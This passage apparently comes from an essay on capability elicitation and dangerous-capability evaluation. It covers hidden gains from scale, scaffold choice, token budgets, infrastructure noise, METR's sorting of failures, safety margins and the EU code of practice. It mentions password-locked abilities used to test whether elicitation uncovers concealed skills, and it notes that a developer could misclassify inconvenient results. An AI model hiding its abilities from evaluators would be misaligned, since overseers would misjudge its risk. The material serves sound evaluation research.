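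The claim has already failed versions of this test. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave old and new models the same task-specific training, the newer ones no longer did better. Because that comparison held compute constant, it is evidence against hidden progress between generations, not against gains from scale. The four stable limits that Zhang and colleagues found are more relevant, because new post-training did not raise the best score at either small or large amounts of compute. The chain-of-thought results for PaLM and the limit on MATH, however, support the claim. Since the claim does badly on one kind of task and well on another, it can be tested, provided that its defenders specify the kind of task in advance.

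A failed attempt to find a hidden advantage is also stronger evidence against one if the attempt was thorough. Suppose someone thinks a larger model is as likely to have a hidden advantage as not, and a thorough attempt would find it 70% of the time if it existed. If that attempt finds nothing, the probability of a hidden advantage should fall from 50% to 23%, and a second, independent failure should lower it to 8%. In practice, second attempts are rarely independent because researchers tend to try the same methods, so the second fall would be smaller. If the first attempt had only a 10% chance of finding the advantage, its failure would lower the probability only from 50% to 47%.

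Someone who holds the opposite view, that pretraining has stopped producing worthwhile gains, can avoid refutation in the same way by crediting every later improvement to reinforcement learning, however much it depended on the underlying model. GPT-4.5 with reasoning training would have tested both positions.

A defender of the hidden-gains claim should therefore say which task class will improve, with what kind of method, at what cost per answer and by when. The reply to Ruthenis met part of this standard by naming computer use when models were still bad at it. But it gave no date, score or indication of how well an older model would do with the same training.

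## How evaluators can allow for capabilities not yet brought out

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait to see which abilities turn up later. The developer has scores from a few weeks of testing, and the usual argument for release is that the model did too badly on tests of dangerous skills to cause serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, calls this an inability safety case.

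The argument depends on the model's failures, which are weaker evidence than its successes. If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into servers, unless it had memorised the solution or the grading was faulty. But a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and budget it was given. A genuine score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and its actual ability can be much higher. Shah and colleagues cite a team that used tools, written reasoning and other techniques to improve performance on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, by up to 20 times.

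Fine-tuning narrows the gap between a model's score and what it can do, but the score still isn't an upper bound on its capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do best with strategies no human would use, so training it to imitate human solutions could miss them.

After release, far more people look for better methods than any test team employs. If each attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a trick that unlocks a dangerous skill, a team that made 50 attempts would find it about 5% of the time, while 10,000 users making one attempt each would almost certainly find it. (Real users copy one another, so their attempts are worth less than this.)

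### The best scaffold for each model, or one for all

An obvious precaution is to try several scaffolds and report the best result. This protects against a bad mismatch, such as the one between GPT-5.4 and CORE-Agent. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) tells evaluators with several versions of a model or scaffold to use the one that performs best.

Testing three scaffolds costs about three times as much as testing one, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 4 points, the highest score will be about 3.4 points above the true value on average. With 20 versions of a scaffold, it will be about 7.5 points above. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another, as METR recommends.

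When evaluators compare models, using the same scaffold for all of them avoids crediting a model for gains that come from its software. But a model that happens to work poorly with that scaffold will look less capable than it is. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparisons, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do.

No single number can serve both purposes, because a ranking based on each model's best scaffold partly reflects how much work went into the scaffolds. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra, is the most honest solution, though it doubles the work.

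Evaluators who customise the scaffold also risk tuning it to the test. METR gives the example of a browsing tool that can't display one web page. Extra code for that page would raise the score without making the agent better at browsing. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks is a warning sign of this. METR also suggests trying an agent that fits the practice tasks less closely.

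Test conditions can differ even when the scaffold is identical, because evaluators usually reach a model through a provider, a company that runs it. Epoch AI tested open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found that some cut answers short or returned nothing. One provider never received the reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Someone who used only that provider would have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

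Providers were also noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than established ones such as Qwen3. Independent evaluators want to test new models as soon as they come out, when these faults are most common, so early scores may understate a new model's improvement.

### Older models and larger budgets

When a new model and a new method arrive together, evaluators can rerun older models with the new method to see how much of the gain it would have produced without the new model. This fills in the missing results of the two-by-two test. But evaluators have to pay to test models that few people still use, and they have to do it before companies withdraw those models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

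An easier check from METR is whether a new model is noticeably worse than earlier generations at basics such as following instructions and using tools in the right format. If it is, the elicitation probably needs work. METR also suggests trying the whole elicitation procedure on a model of known ability, and on one that shows certain abilities only when given a password. If the procedure fails to bring out the locked abilities, it may well miss others.

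Plotting success against the token budget separates models that have run out of ability from models that have run out of tokens. Here is an invented example:

| Token limit per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 36% |
| 4 million | 43% | 50% |
| 16 million | 44% | 63% |

A looks better than B at the lowest limit. But A's curve has nearly levelled off by the highest limit, while B's is still rising, so nobody knows where B's would level off. Running a model separately at all three limits could use 21 times as many tokens as running it at the lowest limit alone. An evaluator could use fewer by running each model once at 16 million tokens and recording how many tokens it had used when it finished each task. This works only if the limit doesn't affect how the model uses its tokens, and an agent that is told it has plenty left may spend longer checking its answer.

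### The computer as part of the test

The test machine's memory and processing power also affect the score, as Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's system guaranteed these amounts but shut down a task's container (the isolated environment where the agent works) as soon as it exceeded them. The official leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses. Anthropic noticed the difference because its scores didn't match the leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing from infrastructure errors.

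It then ran the same Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, in six configurations that ranged from the strict limit (1×) to no limit at all. It gives detailed results for three points on that range:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1×, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | about +2 points, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

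Up to 3×, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose faster than errors fell, because the agent could use approaches that need a lot of memory. On a statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory during the installation, before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and never reach the limit.

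The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in its other models but had not rigorously tested other companies' models. It recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit, about 3× that amount for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also recommends being skeptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

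A 3× limit is sensible for comparing models but not for measuring the most a model can do, because someone who wants to misuse a model can rent a bigger machine.

### Which failures to forgive

After basic elicitation, some failures will remain that have little to do with ability. METR sorts the remaining failures into three kinds and treats each differently:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The scaffold cuts off the instructions, say, or the model refuses on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would probably change. Evaluators should fix these even when they appear in the final test, or count the run as a success.
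- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce these on the practice tasks but leave them alone in the final test.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one told to hurry will make more mistakes. Evaluators may treat these as spurious, or work on them in practice and then accept whatever remains.

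Evaluators can stop practising once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. This limits the work, though someone still has to read every test run in which the agent failed and explain why.

Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate ability. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, counting every crash at the 1× limits as a pass would have added 5.8 points to the score. Anthropic prevented nearly two-thirds of the crashes by raising the limits, but the score rose by only about 2 points, which could have been chance. Fixing the fault and rerunning the task takes more work but gives a better estimate.

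METR called its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall into these groups. A developer could also abuse the sorting by calling inconvenient successes spurious. METR therefore recommends rerunning a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or the task has become easier for people too.

### Later tests and safety margins

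Someone may discover a better elicitation method after the tests are over. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have brought out hidden abilities in models "sometimes long after initial release". Repeating the tests with newer methods can catch such abilities, but it requires keeping a test team and its equipment ready for models that no longer attract much attention. It helps most when the developer can still restrict access to the model. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can't take them back in response to a bad result.

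Between tests, a developer can allow for undiscovered methods by acting before the score reaches the level it considers dangerous. A simple rule is

action level = danger level / (missed today × later improvement)

Suppose a model needs stricter safeguards once its time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 40 hours. The developer thinks a better test team could get 1.5 times the measured horizon today, and that new methods could double that before the next test. The developer should then add the safeguards when the measured horizon reaches 40 / (1.5 × 2), or about 13 hours. If the true factors turn out to be 1.1 and 1.2, it could have waited until about 30 hours, and it will have restricted some models that were safe.

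Choosing the factors is the hard part. If stronger models benefit more from new methods, a developer that relies on how much such methods improved its earlier models will underestimate the gain for a stronger one. For example, writing out steps lowered the smallest LaMDA model's arithmetic score but greatly raised the largest one's, so a margin based on the smallest model would not have covered the largest one's gain.

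METR asks evaluators to state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe their margin is large enough. Ideally, another team would then try to beat their score, and someone would later compare the projected abilities with the model's actual ones. Repeated checks would show whether an evaluator's margins are usually too small.

Developers use a different buffer for models that are still in training, since they can't run every test all the time. Shah and colleagues describe setting a warning level below the dangerous level, with the gap measured in effective compute or months. This gives the developer time to prepare safeguards, but it doesn't correct for a test that failed to bring out an ability.

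### How much elicitation is enough

Shah and colleagues aim for about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would do, including fine-tuning, better prompts and more computation per answer. They admit there is no clear place to stop, because further improvement is always possible. A cautious developer could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but they think this would probably be excessive and the time would be better spent on other safety work. They leave the right amount as "an open question".

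Anthropic has moved away from relying on fixed capability levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original safety policy defined these levels in advance, along with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic replaced it with a substantially different policy in February 2026. AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the company's announcement, reports that Anthropic had found the preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and evaluation science too immature to determine whether a model had crossed one.

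The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and includes a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and external review of those reports. Anthropic says an earlier update, in April, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request such a review. In a written report, evaluators can explain how hard they tried to elicit an ability, which a pass or fail can't convey. But without a fixed threshold, the company also has more freedom to decide that its evidence is good enough, which makes the external review more important.

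The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, reported about elicitation for their models. Reported practices include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts (pass@5) in tests related to weapons of mass destruction. The comparison uses the European Union's code of practice as its standard because the code has the most detailed requirements for elicitation.

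### What the EU code requires

Companies can voluntarily use the code to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models that may pose systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these as currently the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules.

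In the glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), elicitation means technical work to enhance a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". Companies that sign therefore have to look beyond the model as they plan to sell it. The detailed duties, in the text published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cover most of the practices above:

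- Elicitation must be at least state of the art, and must match both what relevant attackers could do and the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users are likely to have.
- Test teams need enough computation for long and repeated runs, and enough engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.
- The safety margin must take account of under-elicitation and of improvements after the tests.
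- A company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if further training, new tools or more computation per answer materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Twenty business days is much longer than some outside evaluators have had. METR had seven days with an early GPT-4.5 and, in 2024, about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models. At the end of the o1 evaluation, many failures still looked fixable, and small changes to the scaffold were still producing large gains. METR could not put a confident upper limit on what the models could do.

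The wording still leaves a lot to judgment. "State of the art" changes as people discover better methods, and a company has to guess how skilled its attackers will be. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample of what a company might write. It draws mainly on the code, but METR does not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the code, a company can skip independent external testing and the six-monthly updates for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. A larger model could pass that check despite hidden gains, because the benchmarks are close to saturation or don't include the tools it needs to perform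 at its best.

To guard against this, the code requires the company to use state-of-the-art benchmarks and allow a wide enough margin for measurement error. The company must also not know of or foresee any difference that would materially increase the risk. But this last condition doesn't cover abilities that nobody has looked for, and a quick benchmark is unlikely to reveal an ability that appears only after hours of work in a suitable scaffold.
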